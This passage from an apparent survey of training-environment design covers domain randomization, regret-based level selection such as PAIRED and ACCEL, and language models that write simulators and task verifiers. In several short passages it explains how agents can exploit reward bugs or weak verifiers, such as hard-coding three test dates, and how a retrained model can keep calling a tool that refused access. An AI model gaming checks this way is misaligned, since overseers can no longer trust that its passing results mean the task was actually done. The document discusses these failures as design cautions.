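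Now suppose the agent has memory and gets a noisy reading of the weight after each step, with error variance σ². It starts with the same guess, but after n readings it can use their average, which has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Over H steps, its total penalty is

w²/3 + σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(H − 1)).

The table gives totals for 100 steps with σ = 1 newton.

| Range of weights | Without memory | With memory |
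|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 1 newtons | 33 | 5.5 |
| 10 ± 3 newtons | 300 | 8.2 |
| 10 ± 6 newtons | 1,200 | 17.2 |

The agent without memory pays for the width at every step, whereas the other pays for it once.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study how much reward the best policy for a randomized simulator loses over H steps on the real system, compared with the best policy for that system. They prove that if the policy can use its whole history, the loss grows roughly with the square root of H, or more slowly if the simulated systems are easy to tell apart. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, without any training on the real system.

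The proof assumes that the real system is one of the simulated ones, that training finds the best policy for the randomized simulator, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other in reasonable time. The last assumption fails for a bicycle robot that falls off the trail while it is still working out the friction.

Wide randomization ranges don't always reduce performance, even for a policy with almost no memory. The bicycle robot's policy receives only current sensor readings and its own last action. Jenelten and colleagues found that it performed about equally well in simulation whether or not they had trained it with randomization. Perhaps the best action depended little on the randomized parameters, or the current readings contained enough information about them.

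### Randomizing something that matters

A designer can also randomize too much. Suppose a kitchen robot has to move pans, 20% of which are hot. In the real kitchen, the hot pans have a red mark. The penalty is 10 for touching a hot pan with the bare gripper and 1 for using tongs on any pan. A robot that uses tongs only for marked pans has an average penalty of 0.2 per pan.

An engineer who wants the robot to ignore superficial colours now gives every pan a mark of random colour, so red no longer predicts heat in training. The bare gripper incurs an average penalty of 2 and tongs incur a penalty of 1, so the best policy is to use tongs for every pan. The robot still does this in the real kitchen, where it incurs five times the necessary penalty. Memory doesn't help, because training never rewarded the robot for learning what the mark means.

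The reward function is the same in both cases and correctly penalizes touching hot pans. The engineer's mistake was to declare that colour should not matter. A better generator would vary the shade, size and position of the mark but keep it on the hot pans. Scenic programs and MiniHack's des-files can express this, but a plain table of independent ranges can't, because the colour has to depend on the temperature.

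Randomizing colour is useful when the designer wants the agent to ignore it. In Brown and Young's mazes, giving the cross a random colour each time would have removed the ambiguity between red things and crosses without changing the reward.

### Who chooses the ranges

Engineers still set many ranges by hand. During development, the bicycle robot failed in ways that the simulation had not shown, such as slipping off a ramp before a jump or hitting the edge of the stairs on landing. Jenelten and colleagues adjusted the ranges and the practice track over several months to address these failures. They ended up randomizing far fewer parameters than in earlier work on the same robot, but over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier. Randomizing the motors' control gains brought no clear benefit. The team doesn't report a controlled comparison on the real robot between a few wide ranges and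 many narrow ones, so the finding is mostly about easier tuning.

Measuring the robot first can narrow a range. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) fits the simulator's parameters to the real robot's movements before randomizing broadly. In the weight example, a measurement that halves w cuts the policy's loss without memory to a quarter of its previous value.

Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), sets the ranges during training. Each range starts as a single value. In some episodes, the algorithm fixes one parameter at an end of its range and records how well the policy does. It moves that end outwards if the average result is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower one.

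The longest-trained policy solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those that needed 26, the hardest scrambles. A policy trained with hand-set ranges solved none. Each percentage comes from only ten attempts. The longest-trained policy had memory, and there is some evidence that it used this memory to adapt. When the researchers erased its memory or disabled a joint in simulation, it slowed down and then partly recovered its speed.

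DORAEMON, a method from *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), turns the same idea into an explicit optimisation problem:

maximise the entropy of p(θ), subject to P(success) ≥ α.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a uniform range it is the logarithm of the width. The algorithm therefore adjusts the training distribution in small steps to make it as broad as possible while the policy still succeeds in at least a share α of episodes. The designer chooses α and defines success, usually as a minimum return. In a test on a real robot arm, a policy trained this way could push a box with an unknown centre of mass.

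*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose the randomization ranges. The model first writes a reward function, and the system trains a policy with it. The system then varies one physical parameter at a time to find the values at which that policy still works. Finally, the language model proposes ranges within these limits, drawing on general knowledge of physics. A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed reward and ranges. Both the reward and the ranges differed, so this result doesn't show how much the ranges contributed.

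*Isaac Lab* now includes automatic domain randomization, with example settings for robot hands. Hand-set ranges are still in use, though, and the bicycle robot and the sprinting humanoid were both trained with fixed ranges for their physical parameters.

A hand-written range reflects what the designer thinks the robot should handle, but these automatic methods widen a range as performance improves, so it reflects what the robot can handle so far. Such a method could widen the colour range of the kitchen robot's marks if always using tongs counted as success, so the designer still has to decide which parameters belong in the table.

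### Which ranges helped a real robot arm

Most robot projects randomize many parameters at once and never find out which ones helped. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, separated them in a study with more than 10,000 real-world trials. They trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, using 100 simulated demonstrations per task. The five tasks included ringing a bell and stacking bowls. The main comparison used imitation of the demonstrations, not reinforcement learning. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates on the real robot were:

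| Randomized in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Camera position and table height helped most. Both change the relation between what the camera sees and where the arm must go, so the model can't ignore them and has to use the image to locate the object instead of repeating a memorised movement. The ranking probably also depends on the widths of the ranges that Jin and colleagues chose, because there is no obvious way to make a range of table heights as wide as a range of colours.

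They also tested redrawing some parameters at every frame instead of once per episode. This raised average success from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for backgrounds, but had little effect for lighting. The real camera doesn't jump between frames, so the camera distribution that trained the better policy was the less realistic one. They kept table height constant within each episode, since a table that moved during a grasp could make the task impossible.

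In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning in an unrandomized simulator raised a model's success rate in real trials from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%. Randomization helped considerably less here than reinforcement learning did.

### Typing errors and broken tools

Researchers have begun to apply the same method to language models that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 22 kinds of disturbance, most of them from bug reports about real systems. The disturbances include typing errors in the user's request, two tools with the same name, misleading tool descriptions and servers that time out. The list has no numerical ranges, but like the bicycle robot's table, it specifies what should not matter.

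Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tasks, applying one of 16 of these disturbances to each task. They compared it with a model trained the same way on the original tasks. Both models got about 64% of undisturbed tasks right. On disturbed tasks, the model trained with disturbances got 46% right, compared with 40% for the other model.

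Zhou and colleagues left the six kinds of runtime error, such as timeouts, out of the training data, but the accuracy lost to these errors still fell from 31.5 to 23.1 percentage points. After an error, the retrained model failed to call any tool again in about 240 cases, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. They conclude that the model had learned to be more persistent, which helps with a temporary fault but could be a nuisance if a tool has refused access for good reason.

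Transfer was weaker between some other disturbances. When tool names and descriptions were misleading, the original model got 18.8% of tasks right. Training only on altered requests and duplicate tools raised this to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading names and descriptions raised it to 30.3%. A designer who knows about a particular disturbance therefore does better to list it than to rely on other disturbances to cover it.

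Here, too, randomization can remove useful information. Some of the altered tasks contain a tool whose name ends in "Fast" although its description lists a higher cost, so the model learns not to rely on such names and may ignore them even where they are accurate. The unchanged score on unaltered tasks suggests that this did little harm here. The benchmark's tasks are short, and the 21 models tested were small open models and OpenAI's older o4-mini, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

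## Choosing levels during training

Unsupervised environment design selects particular levels during training, whereas automatic domain randomization only widens or narrows a range. The designer's file or program determines which levels can exist, such as every 13 by 13 maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. An algorithm then sets how often the agent trains on each one. Dennis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and Samvelyan ran their algorithm on MiniHack levels.

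### Why not choose the hardest levels

An algorithm that picks the levels on which the agent gets the lowest return tends to pick impossible ones, because every agent's return on them is zero. Dennis and colleagues observed this with a simulated hopping robot and an adversary, a second network that learned to lower the robot's return by applying forces to its joints. Once they stopped limiting the strength of these forces, the return fell to zero and stayed there.

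Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar result in mazes. In most of their runs, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that a return-minimising algorithm kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The mouse then did badly on every kind of level.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best possible policy on the same level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

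The table applies this to a mouse that always runs to the corner, with a reward of 1 for the cheese and no discounting.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse earns nothing in the last two rows, but only the middle row has nonzero regret and gives the mouse something to learn.

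With discounting, regret is also higher on easy levels than on hard ones, among the levels the agent fails. At γ = 0.99, cheese five steps away is worth 0.96 and cheese 50 steps away is worth 0.61, so a mouse that finds neither has more regret on the short maze. Once it has learned short mazes, regret is highest on longer ones. The levels therefore get harder as the agent improves, without anyone writing a schedule.

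### PAIRED: a level builder and two players

Nobody usually knows the best possible return on a new level, so an algorithm has to estimate it. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second agent for this:

1. An adversary builds a level. In the maze version, it places the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. Two agents each play the level several times. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison.
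3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the adversary builds an impossible maze, both agents get no reward and neither does the adversary. The adversary earns the most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

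PAIRED's agents solved a hand-designed maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on randomly placed blocks never solved either. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and Maze in none.

The adversary is hard to train, however, because it has to place many blocks before it receives a score. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a racing game the adversary often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can roughly match newer methods after several changes, including a bonus that rewards all three networks for varying their choices.

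### Prioritized level replay: keeping useful levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did without a trained adversary. Their algorithm takes levels from an ordinary generator and stores the useful ones in a list called a buffer:

1. With a fixed probability, the algorithm replays a level from the buffer. Otherwise it takes a new one from the generator.
2. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm scores how much the agent could still learn from it.
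3. High-scoring levels stay in the buffer and push out low-scoring ones.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of replaying a stored level l as

P(l) = (1 − ρ) P_S(l) + ρ P_C(l).

P_S favours levels with high scores, and P_C favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time. The algorithm needs P_C because the agent has changed since it last played those levels, so their scores may be out of date.

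The original score was based on errors in the critic's predictions of future reward. Large errors often mean that the agent is still learning, but on a level with a random outcome they can persist however well the agent plays. The 2021 paper replaced this score with two estimates of regret. Positive value loss counts only the times the agent did better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's predictions from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

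Both estimates rely on what the agent has already achieved. If it has never found the cheese in a maze, its highest recorded return there is zero, so a solvable maze can look just like an impossible one.

Jiang and colleagues (2021) also changed the method so that the agent learns only from replayed levels. It still plays new levels from the generator, but only so that the algorithm can score them. They made this change to tighten a bound on worst-case regret. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of training uses replayed levels. If training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the level-choosing algorithm can improve by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible. This guarantees nothing at p = 0.5, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway, but the gap shrinks to zero as p rises to 1. The modified method,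 robust level replay, also did better on unfamiliar mazes and race tracks.

Out-of-date scores are still a problem. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, study methods that predict a task's difficulty from earlier results, for both simulated robots and language models. They point out that each prediction describes the agent before its latest update, and that the update can change the ranking of tasks, so they train a predictor to estimate difficulty one update ahead. For language models, these methods usually prioritize prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time. This excludes impossible prompts, much as regret does, but it also excludes hard prompts that the model always fails.

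### ACCEL: editing levels

Level replay can only find levels that the generator produces, and a complicated maze may be so unlikely that the generator never produces it. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits levels. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a block. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high.

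In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and repeatedly edited them into structured mazes. With the best and worst quarters of the results excluded, its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, compared with under 80% for robust level replay.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, but one extra block can seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. Such edits waste some computation but do little harm, because the algorithm checks each level before storing it. The method has more trouble with a feature that doesn't affect regret until it changes. If the cheese is in the corner in every stored maze, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret on any of them, so the scores don't lead the algorithm to move the cheese.

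### The minimax regret theorem

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with an objective in which an adversary may choose any distribution Λ over the space of levels:

minimise, over policies π, the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ).

Here G(π; Λ) is the average regret under Λ. If a policy is within ε of the optimum for this objective, its return in deployment is provably within ε of the best possible, for any deployment distribution over the same space of levels.

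An agent that sees the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. If a mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the adversary can concentrate on mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse's regret in those mazes is high, however rarely the designer's generator produced them.

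In the earlier example, a policy within 0.02 of the optimum for a fixed distribution could still lose 0.9 in deployment, while one within 0.02 of the optimum for the minimax objective can lose at most 0.02. But getting within 0.02 on the worst distribution is much harder than getting within 0.02 on average, and no existing algorithm guarantees it. If the adversary falls short of its optimum by δ, the bound becomes 0.02 + δ.

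The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is, but the description language must be able to express some levels that distinguish it from the true goal. For example, if the language can only describe mazes with cheese in the corner, an adversary can't choose a maze with cheese anywhere else.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. They mixed levels from two generators, one that makes ordinary levels and one that makes mostly distinguishing levels. They varied the second generator's share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested every agent on levels from that generator.

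| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with a fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained on a fixed distribution still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on the others. They ran to the corner, went to the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

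The adaptive methods, robust level replay and ACCEL, each used one of two regret estimates. The practical one was the highest return achieved on the level minus the current average. The other used a graph algorithm to calculate the exact best return, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

In most cases, the adaptive methods picked distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, and their agents pursued the true goal even when these levels were too rare for fixed-distribution training to succeed. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the adaptive methods succeeded when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three tasks, even at 0.001%. Level replay with the practical estimate of regret was generally the least robust combination.

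The exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than training on a fixed distribution. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely opens several by chance. If it has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three, the recorded best is far too low and the maze seems to offer little to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels made the problem worse, because a misleading score guided those changes.

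The adaptive runs took nearly twice as long because the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from, but the extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish task, longer training on a fixed distribution eventually worked when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of this training still gave worse results than most adaptive methods achieved in 200 million.

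The threshold in the dish task also depended on what the agent saw. The main experiments marked the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's in one, which encouraged the agent to follow the dish. When each had one layer, every method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. A designer therefore can't assume that a 1% or 10% share of distinguishing levels is safe for other tasks.

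### When the generator never produces a distinguishing level

At 0%, level replay failed because it had nothing to find. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits could move the walls and the mouse but not the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a version of ACCEL in which the last of 12 edits put the cheese on a random square or, in the key task, changed the numbers of keys and chests. With either regret estimate, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none. Another version, which made such edits only as often as the generator produced distinguishing levels, did worse than the main version of ACCEL.

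The list of permitted edits is therefore part of the task description. Whoever writes it has to let the algorithm move the cheese, but doesn't need to suspect that the mouse will run to the corner.

### What happens to the designer's frequencies

An algorithm that adaptively chooses levels overrides the probabilities in a scenario program. This harms training when the best action depends on how often some hidden fact is true.

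In the earlier maze with a hidden exit, trying the left-hand door first is best because the exit is there 90% of the time. But this policy has regret only on levels with the exit on the right, so a regret-maximising algorithm would keep choosing those levels. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret is equally likely to try either door first, so its first choice is wrong 50% of the time, however often the exit is on each side.

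Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see the whole level by adding a term to the bound for this kind of loss. In the door example, the term is 0.4 times the penalty for trying the wrong door first, which is exactly how much worse the 50–50 policy does than always trying the left door.

SAMPLR, which Jiang and colleagues (2022) used on icy race tracks, corrects for this with a second simulator. The algorithm's choice of tracks determines which situations the car gets into, but the car learns what to expect next from ice redrawn in the second simulator.

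The redrawing follows Bayes' rule. The share of ice varied from track to track and averaged 1/16, or about 6%. After 20 stretches of track without ice, the expected share on the rest falls to 1/36, or about 3%. If five of the 20 are icy, it rises to 6/36, or about 17%. The second simulator uses these updated probabilities to draw the ice on the rest of the track, even if the algorithm has picked a track that is half ice.

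Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way until it is near-optimal is also close to optimal under the true frequencies on every level, including rare ones. Training directly at the true frequencies guarantees this only on average.

### Generating tasks and levels as pairs

So far, the task has stayed the same while the level changed. Some agents also have to follow instructions, and a random instruction often makes no sense in a random level, such as "open the red door" in a room with no doors.

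*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which applies level replay and ACCEL to pairs of tasks and levels. The levels are gridworlds with one to six rooms. Each task is a reward machine, a set of stages in which events in the world move the agent from one stage to the next. The machine for "go to a ball, then go to a red square" has three stages, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the last.

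Drawing only tasks that mention objects in the level rules out some impossible pairs of level and task, but a key may still be behind the door it opens. Checking every pair for a solution could be as hard as solving it. Filtering by regret takes less computation, and it works because an impossible pair has zero regret.

ATLAS can edit the level, the task or both. It can also create new problems from an agent's partial progress. If the agent reaches the ball but not the red square, ATLAS can make reaching the ball the whole task, or start a new problem from that point with only the square left to reach.

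Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, and both adaptive methods did far better. ACCEL beat level replay on the problems where agents did worst. It did about as well when it started from one room, one object and a one-step task as when it started from varied random pairs.

The agent receives the reward machine as input, so changing how often each task comes up doesn't create the door problem. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about goals that an agent can observe. The same isn't true of the layout, because the agent sees only a 5 by 5 area in front of it and may have to guess what lies beyond.

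Opponents can also make a level easy or hard. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that chooses the level and the opponent together. The pair with the highest regret may not consist of the level and the opponent that each have the highest average regret.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

All these methods need a simulator that can start from any configuration the algorithm chooses. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that most simulators can do this or need only simple changes.

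They also need a reward that is correct in the rare levels the algorithm finds, which is harder to check. Suppose a bug in one maze out of 10,000 gives the mouse a reward of 5 for bumping into a particular arrangement of walls. With a fixed distribution, the mouse would seldom meet that maze. But the algorithm calculates regret from the reward as written, so a mouse that goes for the cheese, as intended, has a regret of about 4 there, more than on any normal maze. A regret-maximising algorithm would keep returning to that maze, and ACCEL would make copies of it, until the mouse had learned to exploit the bug. If the algorithm estimates regret from the highest return so far, a single accidental bump is enough to start this process.

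The three maze tasks don't test this possibility, because their rewards were correct on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels and still encourage safe behaviour there. Inverse reward design takes a similar approach when a robot meets lava its designer never considered.

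## Language models that write environments and task generators

ACCEL can make only the edits that a person wrote in advance, such as moving a wall or a piece of cheese. A language model can rewrite the program that defines the maze, including its rules and its reward. Researchers now use language models this way to write driving scenarios, game worlds and customer-service tasks, then test or train agents on them.

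### From a prompt to a training environment

Most of these systems use some of the following steps:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A model proposes a task in words | It keeps proposing variations on a few familiar ideas |
| A model writes the code that sets up an episode, advances it, gives rewards and ends it | The code runs, but its rules or rewards are wrong |
| The system runs the code, and a model repairs any errors | The model removes the difficult part of the task to get rid of the error |
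| The system checks that an agent could solve the task | The check accepts impossible tasks or rejects hard ones |
| A filter keeps tasks that are new, or that the agent sometimes solves | It discards tasks that would have exposed a bad habit |
| The agent trains on the remaining tasks | It finds a way to get the reward without doing the task |
| The results go back to the model, which proposes more tasks | The model treats a task that the agent ignored as one that was too hard |

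Errors in the reward are especially hard to notice because they don't crash the program. In *OCTAX*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) turned 21 old arcade games into training environments. For each game, they had to find where its memory stores the score and what marks the end of play. In Pong, one memory location holds both players' scores as two digits, and the agent's score is the first digit minus the second. If a language model wrote the code for this calculation and swapped the digits, the game would run normally, but the agent would learn to let its opponent score.

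### Scenic programs from written descriptions

ScenicNL (2024) turns police crash reports into Scenic programs. It splits the work into several prompts to a language model and passes the compiler's error messages back to the model. According to *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), ScenicNL's developers reported correct syntax in 90% of programs. Correct syntax is a weak test, because a file containing only comments would also pass.

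Bauerfeind and colleagues had 13 language models write Scenic programs for 30 descriptions. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest success rates. About 90% of its programs had correct syntax and 83% produced a simulation, but the simulations often left out important elements or added unintended ones. GPT-4o had lower rates (87% and 70%), yet experts rated its simulations highest among the five models they compared, at 52.8 points out of 100. The reference programs got 93.8. These models are now old, but the results still show that the share of programs that run is a poor measure of how well the programs match their descriptions.

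In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their system splits a description into the road layout, the ego's behaviour, the other objects and any restrictions, then writes the code for each part in turn, using similar examples from a library and the code it has already written. They tested it on 123 descriptions from sources such as crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. About 76% of the programs ran in the simulator. A person compared each of these with its description and found an average match of 76%, which makes the overall accuracy about 58%.

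Roads matched their descriptions 91% of the time, but vehicles, pedestrians and other objects did so only 58% of the time. This is a serious weakness for training, because the objects usually create the situation the ego vehicle is supposed to practise.

The same Gemini model produced no working programs without examples or instructions about Scenic. When Gao and colleagues tested it with ChatScene's method, which assembles ready-made code, only 30% of its programs ran, and with the method from *David vs. Goliath*, only 16% did. The 16% figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates Bauerfeind and colleagues reported, because Gao and colleagues used different descriptions and counted only programs that ran successfully in the simulator.

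Their system also has to fill in whatever a description leaves out. If it can't identify the map, weather or car with enough confidence, it uses the map Town05, clear weather at noon and a Lincoln MKZ. If a designer asks for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, the resulting program may therefore produce 1,000 training scenes that all take place in the same town, at noon, in clear weather.

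In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) translate crash reports into a simpler language before converting them to Scenic. GPT-4o mini fills in fields such as the weather, the road type and each vehicle's behaviour, then checks its entries against the report. A fixed template turns the entries into a Scenic program. The entries matched human-prepared descriptions in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the field. These figures measure how accurately the model extracted details from the reports, but they don't cover the values the template adds, such as 22:00 for night and defaults for missing details.

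A person can correct such choices if there are few programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each program for the near-accidents in *ScenicRules* in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor changes by hand. There are only 27 scenarios, so a person can practically check every one.

### Game worlds written as code

A Scenic program leaves the physics and the reward to other code, but a language model can write those too. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) builds on OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system that showed language models could write a wide variety of new environments that agents could learn. OMNI-EPIC treated each environment as a separate challenge, whereas the new system, DiCode, writes a sequence of environments that prepares an agent for one difficult game.

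The game is Craftax, in which the agent has to find food, make tools and fight monsters in a randomly generated world. DiCode works as follows:

1. It picks an earlier program that the agent completes at least half the time. If that program already has variations, the agent must be failing more than three quarters of its attempts at each of them.
2. A language model reads a description of the program and the agent's success rates, and proposes a new variation.
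3. The model writes Python code for the starting world, some of the rules (such as how much damage a monster does) and a goal.
4. The agent plays briefly, and DiCode discards programs that crash. It generates more programs than it needs because repairing the broken ones wasn't worth the computation.
5. The agent trains on new and stored programs, and spends 20% of its steps in ordinary Craftax.

Mitsides and colleagues call each program a level, but it produces a new layout every episode, so it is a small level generator. One program gives the agent workstations and nearby resources for making iron armour. A later variation removes this help.

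The table compares agents after 2 billion training steps, averaged over eight runs:

| Result in ordinary Craftax | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |

The other methods could choose only among Craftax's random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the agent's equipment. DiCode's freedom to change more than the terrain seems to explain most of its advantage. When the language model could set goals but not change the world, the average return fell to 42.8. It fell to 41.1 when the model received no information about earlier programs or the agent's performance.

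DiCode also adds a bonus for reaching the goal that the language model wrote. The bonus is worth at least twice the agent's average return in ordinary Craftax, which makes it the agent's largest reward in these worlds. Without it, the agent collected Craftax's rewards for simple achievements such as eating and ignored the goal. The language model then had no way to distinguish goals that were too hard from goals the agent hadn't pursued.

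DiCode chooses which programs to reuse by scoring them with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the score can stay high forever if the outcome depends on luck. The original score in prioritized level replay had the same problem.

This score can also fail to detect a bad habit. A mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds in every maze with the cheese there and fails in every other maze, so all the mazes score zero. Unlike regret, this score would stay at zero for the mazes the mouse needs to train on until the mouse found the cheese in some of them by accident.

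### Writing the player as well as the world

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the agents as Python programs. The environments were mazes with keys and doors, two-dimensional obstacle courses and streets in CARLA. In each round, the model wrote several new agents for the latest environment, and the system kept the best one. The model then wrote several harder environments, and the system kept the one where the existing agents did worst.

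An agent written for the latest environment may fail in earlier ones. To avoid this, COvolve keeps all its agents and picks one at random at the start of each episode. It sets the probabilities so that the lowest success rate in any environment is as high as possible. For example, suppose two agents have these success rates:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 20% |
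| Agent B | 40% | 90% |

Using agent A about 38% of the time and agent B otherwise gives a success rate of 63% in both environments. Agent B alone would succeed only 40% of the time in the first environment.

On an unfamiliar CARLA map, COvolve's mixture of agents succeeded in 71% of episodes, compared with 62% for the latest agent alone. These results come from only two runs, so the difference may be due to chance. In three standard maze tasks, both methods succeeded every time.

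Choosing the environments with the lowest success rate risks favouring impossible ones. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by making the language model use prewritten helper functions that ensure each environment is solvable. These functions also limit which environments the model can create, so they are part of the description of the training tasks.

### Tasks for training language models

If the agent is itself a language model, a task can be as simple as a question and a verifier. Reasoning Gym, an open-source library from 2025, contains more than 100 generators for puzzles and problems in areas such as arithmetic and logic. Each has adjustable settings and code that scores the answers. A simple generator in this style might look like this:

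```
def make_task(seed, digits):
    rng = Random(seed)
    a = rng.randrange(10 ** digits)
    b = rng.randrange(10 ** digits)
    return f"What is {a} + {b}?", a + b

def score(answer, truth):
    return float(str(truth) in answer)
```

With `digits` set to 6, the generator can produce any pair of numbers below a million, but both numbers have exactly six digits 81% of the time, and both are below 1,000 only once in a million tasks. The scoring function is also flawed because it accepts any answer that contains the correct digits, so an agent could list many numbers and hope that one is right.

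In *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes generators for skills that an agent lacks. Another model first compares the agent's successful and failed attempts. It looks for skills that are missing in at least 10% of the failures and much less often in the successes. In customer service, one such skill was finding the right record in a large dataset.

For each missing skill, the language model writes a generator that turns a random seed into customer records, a request and a correct solution. The agent handles the request by using software tools and talking to a simulated customer. The verifier then compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer the right result.

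After this training, a 30-billion-parameter model passed 48.2% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark, up from 32.9%. Training directly on the benchmark's tasks raised the model's score only to 37.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the same model improved from 26% to 41% and a stronger model from 68% to 73.2%.

Other researchers wrote the benchmarks, so these gains show that the generated tasks were useful on the whole, though not how many were faulty. The same model wrote each task, its solution and the rules for checking it, so if it got an airline's refund policy wrong, the verifier would reward the agent for making the same mistake.

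Agents that work on a computer usually train on larger packages, which contain an instruction, a container and a verifier. The container is an isolated computer system with the files and software for the task. The instruction might be to fix a program that handles dates, and the verifier might test the program on three dates. An agent could pass by writing code that works only for those three dates. The container supplies the starting state and most of the dynamics, and the verifier supplies the reward. No part of the package specifies how often this kind of task should appear in training.

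### Frequencies that depend on a model and a filter

The frequency of a task depends on how often the language model proposes it, how often the code works and how the filter scores it. Suppose an engineer asks for varied driving tasks and gets the following results:

| | Clear day | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Programs that run | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Share after removing broken programs | 74% | 21% | 5% |
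| Agent's success rate | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Share after weighting by p(1 − p) | 35% | 52% | 13% |

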